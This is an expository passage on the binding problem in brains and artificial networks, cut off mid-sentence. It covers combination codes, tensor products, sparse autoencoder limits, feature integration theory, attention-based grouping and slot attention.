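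*Are Cortical Models Really Bound by the “Binding Problem”?* (1999), by Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio, describes a model of object recognition in which some layers combine simple features into more complex ones, and others pool the same feature over different positions. Each pooling unit passes on its strongest input instead of the sum of its inputs. If three detectors for a corner respond with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the pooled response is 0.9, whereas a sum would be 1.4. A second object therefore changes the response only if it contains a better match for that same corner. With enough moderately complex features, the model can recognize an object among others without a separate binding mechanism.

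The units' preferences can also overlap. A unit that responds to red squares and blue circles, but not to red circles or blue squares, gives 2 for one scene of the minimal pair and 0 for the other. *Three forms of binding and their neural substrates* (Soto, O'Reilly and Busby, 2003) offered overlapping codes of this general kind as an alternative to synchrony, and assigned the rapid storage of whole, arbitrary combinations to the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

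O'Reilly's group later simulated what happens when two objects compete. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, have receptive fields that typically span 10 to 20 degrees, so two objects often fall within the same field. *The Role of Competitive Inhibition and Top-Down Feedback in Binding* (Wyatte, Herd and colleagues, 2012) describes a model in which groups of these neurons inhibit one another. When the model receives a picture of a gun and a bicycle, neurons for features shared by both objects, such as horizontal edges, respond first. Neurons for features of only one object follow, and in the paper's example the bicycle's neurons suppress the gun's. Feedback from higher levels strengthens the winner. The complete model mixed features of the two objects on 4.7% of trials.

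This works for recognizing familiar things, but the model succeeds by dropping one of the objects and using combinations it has already learned. Wyatte and colleagues call this hardwired binding, as opposed to on-demand binding of arbitrary features, though they think the same neural mechanisms serve both.

Binding by location needs fewer units, since pairing 100 values with 1,000 places takes only 100,000. *Neural architecture for feature binding in visual working memory* reports that participants' memory errors matched a model of this kind, in which neurons join colour to location and orientation to location, with no sign of a direct link between colour and orientation. This scheme works poorly only when two objects occupy the same place, as when two sheets of dots move through each other.

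The set of combination units may also change with experience. A talk at the Vision Sciences Society symposium presented evidence that, with training, people can find a target defined by a specific combination of features almost as easily as one that "pops out" because of a single feature. Perhaps the brain builds units for the combinations it needs often, and so would never need all ten billion.

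### Is binding a special problem?

Some researchers conclude that vision has no binding problem to solve. Vincent Di Lollo argued in 2012 that the problem was ill-posed because it assumes the brain first separates an object's features. Jeremy Wolfe disagreed in *The binding problem lives on* (2012). Scholte and de Haan revived Di Lollo's argument with more evidence in *Beyond binding* (2025).

Part of their evidence comes from stroke patients. If separate areas handled colour and motion, damage to one area should impair one feature and spare the others. Their group tested more than 300 patients on eight features, including colour, shape, texture and motion, in each half of the visual field. They found no consistent relation between deficits and damage to the areas that supposedly specialize in those features, although they found the expected link between damage to early visual areas and blind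 regions of the visual field. They also reexamined famous single cases. The patient L.M., known for losing only her perception of motion, also had trouble with some two-dimensional shapes and with copying complex figures.

Scholte and de Haan propose that the visual cortex represents combinations of features that occur together in nature, such as the colours and textures of fruit. Deep neural networks trained on images learn such combinations, and Scholte and de Haan think the structure of natural images keeps their number manageable. They attribute illusory conjunctions to laboratory displays that pair features arbitrarily and flash them briefly.

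Derek Arnold's reply, *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, focuses on consistent perceptual errors. In one display, red dots drift one way and green dots the other way in the centre, while the pairing is reversed at the edges. People who look near the centre can see the central pairing across the whole display. In another display, a pattern changes colour halfway through each period of rotation, so each colour appears equally with both directions, yet people report that it mostly turns clockwise while green. Both errors persist beyond a brief flash. Arnold also points out that the stroke study did link impaired motion perception to damage in two regions, the right temporo-parietal junction and the right lateral occipital cortex. Neither is the classical motion area MT, so the finding is stronger evidence against the general claim that deficits have no particular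 location than it is for the old map of specialized areas.

The evidence that neurons respond to several features at once is also weaker than it looks, because it matters how a neuron combines them. A neuron that adds its responses to "red" and "square" gives 2 for both scenes of the minimal pair. A neuron that fires only when red and square occur in the same object gives 1 for one scene and 0 for the other, so only this second neuron distinguishes the two pairings. Scholte and de Haan cite recordings from ferrets in which different combinations of orientation, length and motion activated the same neurons. Taken alone, that finding makes the neurons' activity more ambiguous.

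The point about natural scenes is stronger, and it gives good reason to think that ready-made combinations handle much of everyday vision. But someone who has never seen a blue zebra can still tell which animal in a picture is the blue one, and not all image models share this ability. Roelfsema asked the image generator DALL·E 2 for a blue zebra and a red giraffe and got a red zebra and a blue giraffe. Scholte and de Haan themselves list as an open question how networks avoid the combinatorial explosion and still generalize to new situations. Roelfsema and Thomas Serre continued the dispute in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2026), and Scholte and de Haan (2026) answered with a position they summarize as "specialization without segregation".

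### Binding by multiplication

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a general way to build combinations from separate features, the tensor product. For two features, it multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a matrix. Let red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1), with a row for each position in the colour vector and a column for each position in the shape vector. A red square then has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding the matrices of the two objects in each scene gives:

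| | Red square with blue circle | Blue square with red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Top row (red) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom row (blue) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two scenes have different matrices but the same row and column totals, which make up the bag of features.

To find the colour of the square, the network multiplies the matrix by the vector for square. The result is the first column, which is (1, 0), or red, in the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the second. Multiplying by the vector for circle gives the second column.

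Adding the question to the stored activity would not work, because changing the question from "square" to "circle" would then shift the answer in the same way in both scenes. The correct answer has to change from red to blue in one scene and from blue to red in the other. A readout with fixed weights can still detect one particular combination, such as a red square, but each question needs different weights.

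With these simple vectors, the four entries of the matrix are the four combination units from the start of this section. Smolensky's method also works when each feature is a pattern across many units, and it then treats new combinations the same way as familiar ones. If the patterns overlap, the answer contains a trace of the other object's colour.

Tensor products get large quickly. Two vectors of 100 numbers produce a matrix of 10,000, and a product of ten vectors with ten numbers each has ten billion entries, the same total as before. Later researchers compressed the products into vectors of the original length, which makes the answers approximate. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) report in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that searches for such codes in trained networks had produced mixed results. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, found little evidence of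 them, while recurrent networks showed some signs of tensor products. Researchers have since measured multiplicative codes in vision transformers.

### What a sparse autoencoder lists

Someone who inspects a trained network faces the reverse task, which is to work out what a vector of activity contains. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on another model's activity. In the notation of Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, it computes

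F(x) = τ(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), and then x̂ = W_d F(x) + b_d.

Here x is a vector from the model, for example from its residual stream. The matrix W_e turns it into a much longer list of numbers, and τ sets most of them to zero. The matrix W_d then rebuilds x as closely as possible from the few that remain. Each number in the list is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, which is a column of W_d. Researchers look at the texts that activate a latent and give it a label, such as "deception" or "New York". These labels provide a readable list of which latents are active.

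An SAE cannot recover pairings from a bag of features, but the model's activity may well contain them. Suppose the activity is (1, 0, 0, 1) for one scene and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the other, with positions for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. An SAE with latents only for single features would have these directions:

- red: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- blue: (0, 0, 1, 1)
- square: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- circle: (0, 1, 0, 1)

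The difference between the two scenes, (1, −1, −1, 1), is perpendicular to the red, blue, square and circle directions. The best reconstruction of either scene is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with all four features equally active. The model represents which color goes with which shape, but the SAE leaves that information in the reconstruction error, so it doesn't appear in the list of active features.

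An SAE with a latent for each combination reconstructs both scenes perfectly. With two colours and two shapes, this takes no more latents than before, but ten colours and ten shapes need 100 combination latents instead of 20 single ones. Using both kinds of latent saves little, because the 20 colour and shape directions span only 19 of the 100 dimensions, leaving 81 for the pairings. Other tools that output lists of concepts must also either omit relations or list every combination. One example is the J-lens, Anthropic's 2026 method for listing the words that an internal state disposes a model to say.

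### Relations hidden in a sum

A model might also keep relations apart without multiplying features. Wattenberg and Viégas use the example of a duck sitting on a capybara. Before adding the two animals' vectors, the model could transform each one with a matrix that depends on its role:

r = Ax + By,

where x is the animal on top and y is the animal below. If A and B are sufficiently different, swapping the animals changes r. Another part of the model can recover the animal on top by comparing r with the transformed version of each animal's vector. The attention step in a transformer does something similar when it copies information from one position to another, because each attention head applies its own matrix to what it copies.

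This saves directions when there are few roles. For 1,000 entities and two roles, a model needs 2,000 directions, while one direction for every ordered pair of entities would take a million. The model must assign the roles consistently, though. Giving the first object one matrix and the second object another would separate the red-and-blue scenes, but giving colours one matrix and shapes another would leave both scenes with the same total.

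An SAE trained on such activity would probably find a separate latent for each entity in each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo features". A researcher might label two of them "duck" without noticing that one represents a duck on top and the other a duck below, so the labels would lose a relation that the SAE had captured. Finding a single matrix that maps many latents onto their duplicates would be strong evidence for such a code and would help researchers label the latents correctly.

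Echo features could also mislead interventions. In Wattenberg and Viégas's hypothetical example, a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one, so the model represents toxic content in two directions, one for the current token and one for the previous token. A probe trained at the end of a prompt, where the last word is harmless, may learn only the previous-token direction. The probe predicts toxic text well, but removing that direction may have little effect if the next word depends mainly on the current-token direction.

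If a network uses compressed tensor products, m features can generate up to m² combinations, each with its own direction. An SAE's training data may include "inspiring" and "architecture" often enough for it to learn a latent for each, but "inspiring architecture" too rarely for it to learn one for the combination. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that an SAE misses in this way "dark matter". They also note that an early SAE study at Anthropic found one latent for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. We would expect this pattern if the network used combination codes, but it could have other causes, and Wattenberg and Viégas present most of their account as conjecture.

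### Adding adjectives to nouns

If latents represent separate features that combine without changing one another, adding a feature should activate more latents and leave the others active. Bolik and colleagues tested this first on artificial data. They generated vectors as sums of up to 100 known features in 50 dimensions, trained SAEs on them, and compared the latents for a pair of features with the combined latents for each feature alone. The overlap scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Sufficiently wide SAEs also did well on larger versions of the test with up to 5,000 features.

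They then ran language models on phrases such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They built 200 sequences, each with one noun and up to five adjectives, and recorded which latents were active at the noun. Typically, about 20% to 60% of the latents active for the noun alone switched off when adjectives were added, and more switched off as the phrase became longer. These latents should have stayed on, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

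Bolik and colleagues examined several explanations for the loss. Interference between overlapping directions seemed too weak to account for all of it. They also considered whether a specific latent, say for yellow tools, replaces a general one, but SAEs designed to reduce this effect lost latents at similar rates. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation. Their signal at the noun had usually faded to around zero, which suggests that the model had stopped representing that information without actively suppressing it.

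The results show that a latent labelled "shovel" does not reliably indicate whether the text mentions a shovel. They are weaker evidence about binding. A noun's vector also reflects its context, so some latents may have responded to the bare phrase "a shovel" and would correctly switch off when an adjective intervened. The experiment also had no minimal pairs, such as "a yellow shovel and a red bucket" and "a red shovel and a yellow bucket", which could have shown whether sets of latents preserve the pairings even if individual latents switch on and off.

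### Removing and combining latents

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, asked whether the effects of latents on a model's behaviour add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token position and tried 384 of the 65,536 possible ways to keep some and remove the rest. Each time, they ran the rest of the model and measured a behaviour, such as its preference for the correct verb form. They used 256 results to fit a prediction and the other 128 to test it.

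The simplest prediction gives each latent a fixed effect and adds up the effects of the latents that remain. Across 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours, its ranking of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations. Adding the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms helped less, so the gain did not come merely from having more terms.

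To test whether the SAE's directions mattered, Ma and colleagues also rotated the 16 contributions into other directions that spanned the same space and had the same total. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, individual effects left a median of about 2% of the variation unexplained with the SAE's directions and 12% with the rotated ones. The SAE's directions did better in all 18 comparisons, so they divide the activity into parts that act more independently than an arbitrary division does.

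Individual effects were less predictive for steering, in which researchers add directions to a model's activity to change what it does. The researchers combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B in 1,024 ways and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. Individual effects predicted the ranking of the combinations with a correlation of only 0.587. Adding terms for pairs of directions raised the correlation to 0.779, which still left about 39% of the variation unexplained. Someone who tests steering directions one at a time can therefore be badly wrong about what they do together.

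In the first experiment, Ma and colleagues left the reconstruction error, the other latents and all other token positions unchanged. If the model stored its pairings there, every run still had them, so high additivity does not show that a list of latents contains everything the model needs. An interaction between two latents does not show that they are bound either, because later layers can combine features for many reasons. To connect the result to binding, researchers would have to compare the pair terms across prompts that use the same words in opposite roles.

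### Neurons and latents

Combination neurons and combination latents both preserve a pairing because a single unit codes for it, and both are easiest to acquire for combinations that occur often. Coding for partial combinations also takes fewer units than coding for complete ones. For example, a latent for "user as deceiver" would be more useful to an auditor than separate latents for "user" and "deceive", and it would not require a different latent for each person the user might deceive.

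A brain's fixed number of neurons limits how many can code for combinations. Researchers can make an SAE as wide as their compute budget allows, but they run short of examples of rare combinations and time to label the latents. Superposition, in the interpretability sense, also lets the model itself represent many combinations, some of which may have a direction in the model but no latent in the SAE.

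A neuron is part of the brain, and its spikes affect other neurons, whereas a latent is part of a description that researchers fitted to a model afterwards. An animal could not distinguish the two scenes of a minimal pair if no neuron anywhere in its brain did, but a model may still distinguish them when no latent does. If a latent does distinguish them, it provides the same kind of evidence as a successful probe until an intervention shows that the model uses the difference.

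Token positions also complicate the comparison, because they can indicate which features belong together, as location does in vision. In "the red square and the blue circle", attention can copy "red" to the position of "square" and "blue" to the position of "circle". An SAE applied at each position would then list red with square and blue with circle, so the pairing would be visible even if no latent represented a combination. Merging the lists from the whole sentence into one would lose the pairing.

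## Binding by attention

Location can also keep features correctly paired in vision, if the visual system processes one place at a time. When it processes the red square, the four units from the first example give (1, 0, 1, 0), and when it moves to the blue circle, they give (0, 1, 0, 1), so the features of the two objects are never added together. Treisman and Gelade (1980) built a theory of binding on this idea in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*. This kind of binding needs neither a timing signal nor a neuron for every combination, but it takes time because the viewer has to attend to the objects in turn.

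### Feature integration theory

The theory divides vision into two stages. In the first, the visual system automatically registers simple features, such as colour, orientation and direction of motion, across the whole visual field at once. In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Treisman later described this stage as a set of maps for different features. Activity in the map for red shows that something red is in view. In the second stage, attention selects a place on a master map of locations linked to all the feature maps and retrieves the features there. Those features become a single object, and attention moves on.

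Attention spread over the whole scene retrieves features but not which ones belong together. Treisman and Gelade predicted that people would then sometimes combine features at random and see illusory conjunctions. Expectations limit these errors, so people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky.

The theory also implies that someone can detect a feature without knowing where it is. In one experiment, participants briefly saw a grid of red Os and blue Xs that also contained either an orange letter or an H. They had to report which of the two appeared and where. Even when they misplaced it by more than one square, they identified it correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

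### Searching for a combination

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from visual search. Six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Every other letter shared either its shape or its colour, so only the combination identified it. In another condition, they looked for either a blue letter or an S among the same surrounding letters, so a single feature was enough to identify the target. The displays contained 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. The table shows how many milliseconds each additional letter added to the response time.

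| Target | When present | When absent |
|---|---|---|
| Green T | 28.7 | 67.1 |
| Blue letter or S | 3.1 | 25.1 |

The times for the green T fit a search that checks one letter at a time and stops at the target. If each check takes t milliseconds, a person needs Nt milliseconds to establish that none of N letters is the target, but t(N + 1)/2 on average to find a target that is present. Each additional letter should therefore add half as much time when the target is present as when it is absent. The measured ratio was 0.43, and t comes to about 60 ms. Based on the lines fitted to the data, people needed about 1.26 seconds to find the green T among 30 letters and 0.54 seconds to find the blue letter or S.

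When only one letter was in view, the green T took no longer than the other targets. It took longer only when there were other objects whose features could be mixed up with its own.

Treisman and Gelade tested whether the search was slow just because the task was hard by asking people to find a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. This took much longer on average than finding the green T, but the time did not rise in a straight line with the number of ellipses. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't produce the letter-by-letter pattern.

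They also wondered whether practice would create a "green T" detector, but two participants who completed 1,664 trials of the task showed no sign of switching to a parallel search. The training effects described at the Vision Sciences Society symposium suggest that combination units can form, but evidently not after every kind of practice.

### Guided search

Search time can rise in a straight line with the number of items even if people don't check the items one at a time. Pashler (1987) proposed that people take in a clump of several items at once and move from clump to clump. In one of his experiments, people answered faster when the display contained extra targets, which would not happen if they always checked every item before answering.

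Treisman later found that some combinations of features are much easier to spot than others. When the features were very distinct, people quickly found a particular combination of colour and size, but were slow to find one of motion and orientation. This pattern doesn't match what physiologists know about neurons that respond to combinations of features. Many visual neurons respond to orientation together with size or motion, while colour and motion seem to follow separate pathways. Yet people find combinations of colour and motion fairly easily and have trouble with those that involve orientation.

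Jeremy Wolfe's guided search model keeps the two stages but lets the first direct the second. Suppose the target is a red vertical bar among 15 green vertical and 15 red horizontal ones. Each location gets one point for red and one for vertical, so the target scores 2 and every other bar scores 1. Attention goes to the highest score first. It would find the target at once if the signals were perfect, but noise makes it visit a few other bars before the target. Search time then depends on how distinct the features are. The model adds the points separately at each location, so it does not mix points from different objects.

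Treisman's own explanation was similar. Someone looking for a green bar that moves up and down can reject everything that moves sideways, and any green bar left must be the target. This weakens the link between search and binding, since people can find a combination quickly without binding the features of every object they reject.

### Illusory conjunctions and guesses

Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested the prediction about illusory conjunctions in 1982. They flashed a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end. Participants had to report the digits first, then any letters they had seen and their colours. Reporting the digits first kept them from attending to each letter in turn. On about one-third of trials, participants gave a letter a wrong colour from elsewhere in the display, nearly as often as they reported a correct pairing.

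A participant who reported a wrong pairing may not have perceived one. They may have missed a colour and guessed, or seen the pairing correctly and forgotten it while naming the digits. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes in detail a second task from the same study, which helps separate mispairings from other errors. Participants had to say whether a display contained a particular coloured letter, such as a red N.

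| Example display | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Red N, green X, blue S | 68% |
| Green N, red X, blue S | 35% |
| Green N, brown X, blue S | 22% |

The last display contains no red, so mispairing cannot produce a red N, but people still reported one 22% of the time. Mispairing can explain roughly the extra 13 percentage points in the middle row. That effect is real but much smaller than the raw error rate.

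Even those 13 points could have arisen because people said yes after noticing an N and something red. Treisman and Schmidt therefore gave participants five coloured letters and asked whether any two matched in both shape and colour. The number of mispairings that could create a false match predicted the errors, independently of how many features matched.

Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, use a correction for experiments in which participants name the colour of a target letter. There are four possible colours, and each display contains two, one on the target and one on a distractor. Someone who guesses at random names the target's colour a quarter of the time, the distractor's colour a quarter of the time and an absent colour half the time. Guessing should therefore produce half as many distractor colours as absent colours:

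illusory conjunctions ≈ distractor colours − ½ × absent colours.

If a participant names the distractor's colour on 20 trials and an absent colour on 16, guessing accounts for about 8 of the 20, leaving about 12 that guessing does not explain.

The correction assumes that people guess among all four colours. Someone who has registered pink and green, but not which letter was which colour, would guess between those two and never name an absent colour. Their wrong guesses would all count as illusory conjunctions, even if they never had the impression of a wrongly coloured letter. Whether such errors are perceptions matters more for theories of what people see than for binding, because the person lacked the pairing in either case.

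Ashby, Prinzmetal and colleagues (1996), in *A formal theory of feature binding in object perception*, approached the problem by modelling where the errors come from. In the model that Ashby and colleagues propose, people bind features wrongly because they are uncertain where the features are. A simplified calculation shows the consequence. Suppose that two letters are a distance D apart, that the perceived position of each colour varies around its true position with standard deviation σ, and that the viewer gives the colour that seems further left to the letter on the left. The chance of swapping the colours is

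P = Φ(−D / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 24% when D equals σ, 8% at twice that distance and 2% at three times. If unattended features simply floated free, as in the original theory, distance should make no difference.

### Crowding, memory and grouping

Distance does matter in most experiments. Henderson and McClelland note that illusory conjunctions usually occur between close neighbours and become rarer as the spacing grows. They attribute these errors largely to crowding, the interference between nearby objects away from the centre of gaze. In a 1995 experiment by Prinzmetal and colleagues, the errors persisted when the letters stayed in view for 15 seconds, and also when there was no second task. Such errors are weak evidence about what happens when people divide their attention.

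A smaller group of experiments found mispairings between objects too far apart for crowding. These results are more relevant to feature integration theory, but also harder to reproduce. Several of Henderson and McClelland's first attempts found no effect, and they found it reliably only after closely copying an experiment by Asher Cohen and Richard Ivry. Errors then depended mainly on whether the target letter was next to a digit and closer than the digit to the centre of gaze. The position of the other letter hardly mattered, although the theory predicts more errors when both letters fall within the attended region.

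Memory explains some of these errors. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when participants reported the letter before the digits. In another, a cue after the display indicated which to report first, and the effect shrank but did not disappear. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, had already pointed out that Treisman and Schmidt's comparison between loaded and unloaded attention also changed the exposure time, the delay before the report and people's uncertainty about the target's location.

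Prinzmetal's experiment shows that location is not the only influence on which features people wrongly combine. Participants looked for a plus sign in displays of circles arranged in two lines. Some displays had a vertical bar in one circle and a horizontal bar in another, which people could wrongly join into a plus. They did so on 22% of trials when the bars were in the same line and 15% when they were in different lines, though the bars were equally far apart in both cases. When the two bars had the same orientation, participants reported a plus on only 7% and 5% of trials. Some grouping must therefore happen before or during the mispairing. Five of the twelve participants said, without being asked, that they had seen more pluses or bars than the instructions allowed for, so at least some of the errors seem to have been perceptual.

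### The patient R.M.

A man known as R.M. mispaired the features of objects in plain view. Two strokes had damaged both sides of his posterior parietal cortex, which processes location. He could read single letters and name single colours, but when Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman showed him a red X and a yellow O, he might report a yellow X, according to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*. He also mispaired sizes and shapes, and told the researchers that a colour was "floating off to one side".

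R.M.'s case is strong evidence that correct binding depends on spatial processing, as Treisman had predicted, but weaker evidence that attention does the binding. *A world unglued*, a review of patients who can see only one or a few objects at a time, notes that he was also very poor at reporting where items were on a screen. If he could not tell where the colours were, the location uncertainty in Ashby and colleagues' model would produce the same errors even if his attention were intact.

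Evidence from other patients suggests that binding has several stages. *The Importance of Being Relevant* describes G.K., who also had parietal damage on both sides but could still combine parts into shapes. *The neuropsychology of visual feature binding* (Humphreys and Riddoch, 2005) concludes from such cases that different brain regions probably support different forms of binding.

### From places to objects

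Attention to a place cannot separate two objects that occupy it, yet several experiments have shown that people can attend to one of two overlapping objects. Large objects pose the opposite problem, because the visual system has to join many places into one object before it can collect all the features. The Psychonomic Society's *AP&P Digital Event* includes the objection that the theory does not specify what kind of space attention works in. Positions relative to the eye, for example, change with every eye movement.

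The Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind* describes a patient from one of Treisman's lectures who illustrates the role of objects. He had Balint's syndrome, caused by parietal damage on both sides, and could see only one object at a time. He reported a single colour when he looked at separate elements of two colours, but reported both when lines joined the elements into two-coloured pairs, because the lines made each pair a single object.

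Treisman revised the theory to include three mechanisms. A window of attention selects a location, the visual system suppresses locations that contain unwanted features, and feedback strengthens activity at the location of the attended object. She suggested that all three work through signals returning to V1 or V2. She also proposed that the brain opens a temporary "object file" for whatever appears at a particular place and time, and updates the file as the object moves or changes.

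### Labelling an object by firing rate

In Roelfsema's theory, attention binds an object's features by making the neurons that represent them raise their firing rates together. Suppose the four units in the red-and-blue example each fire 40 times a second at first, and attention to the red object raises the rate of the units for its features to 50.

| Unit | Red square with blue circle | Blue square with red circle |
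|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 | 50 |
| Blue | 40 | 40 |
| Square | 50 | 40 |
| Circle | 40 | 50 |

The higher rate is a binding label. A later neuron can respond to it by counting spikes, without the precise timing that synchrony requires.

The process has two phases. First, signals travel up through the visual areas and activate neurons according to which features each one responds to. Attended and unattended objects produce similar responses at this point. Then feedback from higher areas and connections within each area spread extra activity through the neurons that represent the attended object. Researchers have found this extra activity in subcortical structures and in most of the cortex, including areas for shape, motion and location.

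The spread of extra activity between areas explains how knowing one feature of an object can help a person find another. Someone searching for a shape keeps it in memory, which increases the activity of neurons that respond to that shape and, through them, of neurons that represent its location. When a cue indicates a location instead, the extra activity spreads the other way and makes the shape there easier to identify.

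Firing rate also depends on other things, especially contrast. A bright blue circle might drive its neurons at 50 spikes a second without any attention. Roelfsema answers that attention strongly affects some V1 neurons and hardly affects others. The second group provides a measure of contrast, so comparing the two groups can isolate the effect of attention. Researchers have decoded contrast and attention from V1 at the same time. It is less clear whether later areas make the same comparison.

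Shadlen and Movshon objected that synchrony labels a group without explaining how the brain computes it. Binding by attention answers this objection better, because the extra activity starts at one point and spreads to neurons for parts that touch, line up or share a colour, and this spread computes the grouping. In the drawing of overlapping arrows, though, the extra activity could still spread into the wrong arrow. Feedback from areas that recognize whole shapes might prevent this for familiar objects, but would help less with new ones.

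### Figures, backgrounds and late silencing

V1 neurons respond more strongly to a figure than to its background, even when the two differ only in texture. In one type of display, short lines inside a square have a different orientation from those outside. The increase in response covers the whole square and stops abruptly at its edge. In a u-shaped figure, it covers the legs but not the gap between them. Curve tracing, described earlier, produces a similar increase that moves along the attended curve.

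These recordings show that an experimenter can decode the grouping from firing rates. Kirchberger and colleagues tested whether the animal uses the late activity. They trained mice to detect either a striped pattern, called a grating, on a plain grey background or a textured figure on a textured background. They then used light to silence V1 at different times.

| V1 silenced | Grating on grey | Figure on texture |
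|---|---|---|
| From the start of the response | Impaired | Impaired |
| Just after the first response | Spared | Impaired |

The first wave of activity was therefore enough to detect a grating but not to separate a figure from its background. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the light removed all late activity in V1, including any unrelated to the increase for figures. The figure task may also need more processing time than the grating task. A more specific test would remove only the difference in late activity between figure and background.

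The task also differs from the original binding problem, because a mouse can separate a figure from its background by grouping places together, without deciding which of two colours belongs to which of two shapes. Silencing V1 late while an animal reports the pairings in a minimal pair would directly test whether that decision depends on late V1 activity.

### One object at a time

If attention labels an object by spreading through it, grouping should take longer for larger objects and proceed one object at a time. Houtkamp and Roelfsema asked people to trace several curves and found that participants grouped only one curve at a time.

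Jeurissen and colleagues examined the spread in line drawings. People judged whether two cues were on the same object. They took longer when the cues were further apart, and the delay was greater in narrow parts of the object than in wide ones. The researchers explained this with circles that grow to fit the width of the object. They counted the fewest circles needed to get from one cue to the other inside the outline. A path through a giraffe's neck, for example, would need more and smaller circles than a path of the same length through its body.

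The predicted times correlated with the measured ones at 0.76, so the model accounts for about 58% of the variation between pictures. Roelfsema suggests that neurons with large receptive fields in higher areas carry the spread quickly across wide regions, while narrow regions need V1's finer resolution. This also explains why people trace a curve more slowly when another curve runs close to it. We can't tell from reaction times which neurons are responsible, but the times fit the gradual increase that electrodes have recorded in monkeys.

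The theory is less clear about how people keep track of several objects. A single label separates the attended object from everything else, which is enough for two objects, because the remaining features must belong to the other one. With n objects of different colours and shapes, the label leaves (n − 1)! possible pairings of colour and shape among the rest. Attending to one of five objects, for example, reduces the possible pairings from 120 to 24. Attention could bind the other objects one at a time, but the brain would have to store each result before the label moved on.

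Different firing rates could in principle label several objects at once. Roelfsema considers this unlikely because it is hard to see how neurons would pick out, for example, the group with the second-highest rate. He accepts that the brain can represent several familiar combinations at once, since dedicated neurons already represent them. For unfamiliar combinations, Treisman's concept of object files describes what the brain must store but not how neurons store it. Soto and colleagues propose that the hippocampus rapidly stores arbitrary combinations, which could partly explain how.

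### Attention in a transformer

The attention step in a transformer has the same name but is a different operation. A head computes three vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query at position i and the key at position j determine how much position i takes from position j:

a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the query and the sum covers every position the head can read. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and after a further matrix multiplication the result goes into the vector at position i.

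In the visual cortex, attention makes the neurons that represent an object more active. A transformer head leaves the vector it reads from unchanged and writes a transformed copy of that vector's content to another position. It also connects any two positions directly, so information doesn't have to spread through the positions between them.

The difference in number matters more for binding. Roelfsema's theory allows only one attended group at a time, whereas a transformer computes separate weights for every position, in many heads at once, so it can pair both colours with their shapes in the same step. The theory's limit therefore gives no reason to expect the same limit in a transformer. A large weight also does not mean that the model has selected an object, since heads move information about grammar, word order and much else.

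Transformer attention still resembles visual attention in that both select among inputs before adding them. Suppose a model has to give the colour of the square, and a head at the answer position gives equal weight to the positions that hold the two colours. The head outputs 0.5 v(red) + 0.5 v(blue) in both scenes of the minimal pair, which doesn't show which colour belongs to the square. If the head gives 0.95 of its weight to the position that holds the square's colour, its output is mostly v(red) in one scene and mostly v(blue) in the other. Visual attention prevents the same confusion by favouring one object's features over another's.

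Both systems also need a way to find what to select. Spatial attention uses location, and R.M.'s errors show what can happen when location is unreliable. A transformer head needs a key that matches its query, such as a trace of "square" at a position that also holds "red". The attention weights can then retrieve the colour, but only because an earlier step has put the shape and colour together or marked them as a pair.

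## Artificial networks designed to bind

In 2020 Greff and colleagues argued that the binding problem was the root cause of neural networks' frequent failure on new arrangements of things they have already learned. For example, programs trained to play the video game Breakout failed when researchers shifted the paddle slightly. Greff and colleagues reasoned that a network's architecture and weights largely determine where information goes, and neither changes after training, so the network cannot adjust its routing to join whatever features occur together.

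They divided the problem into three parts. Segregation is turning raw input into entities, for example by working out which pixels make up an apple. Representation is keeping the features of different entities apart inside the network. Composition is using the entities to draw new inferences, such as what would happen if the apple and a pear changed places. They thought networks needed built-in tendencies to help them learn all three.

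The diagnosis now looks too strong. A transformer computes its attention weights from the input, so its routing changes from one sentence to the next. *A Survey of Brain-Inspired Mechanisms for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Leon, 2025) reviews evidence that ordinary transformers learn to bind without any component designed for it. In one study, a standard transformer was trained on many short tasks, each with its own small invented language. After training, it matched people's ability to apply the rules to new combinations and made similar mistakes. Training had produced an ability that Greff and colleagues expected to come from special designs.

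Those designs are still informative, because the people who built them chose where the binding would be.

### Slot attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, gave a network a small set of vectors called slots, each of which can hold any object. An image network first produces a feature vector for each place in the picture. The slots start as random vectors, and the network compares every slot with every place, using keys and queries as a transformer head does:

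M(i, j) = k_i · q_j / √D,

where k_i is the key for place i, q_j is the query for slot j, and D is their length. The share of place i that goes to slot j is

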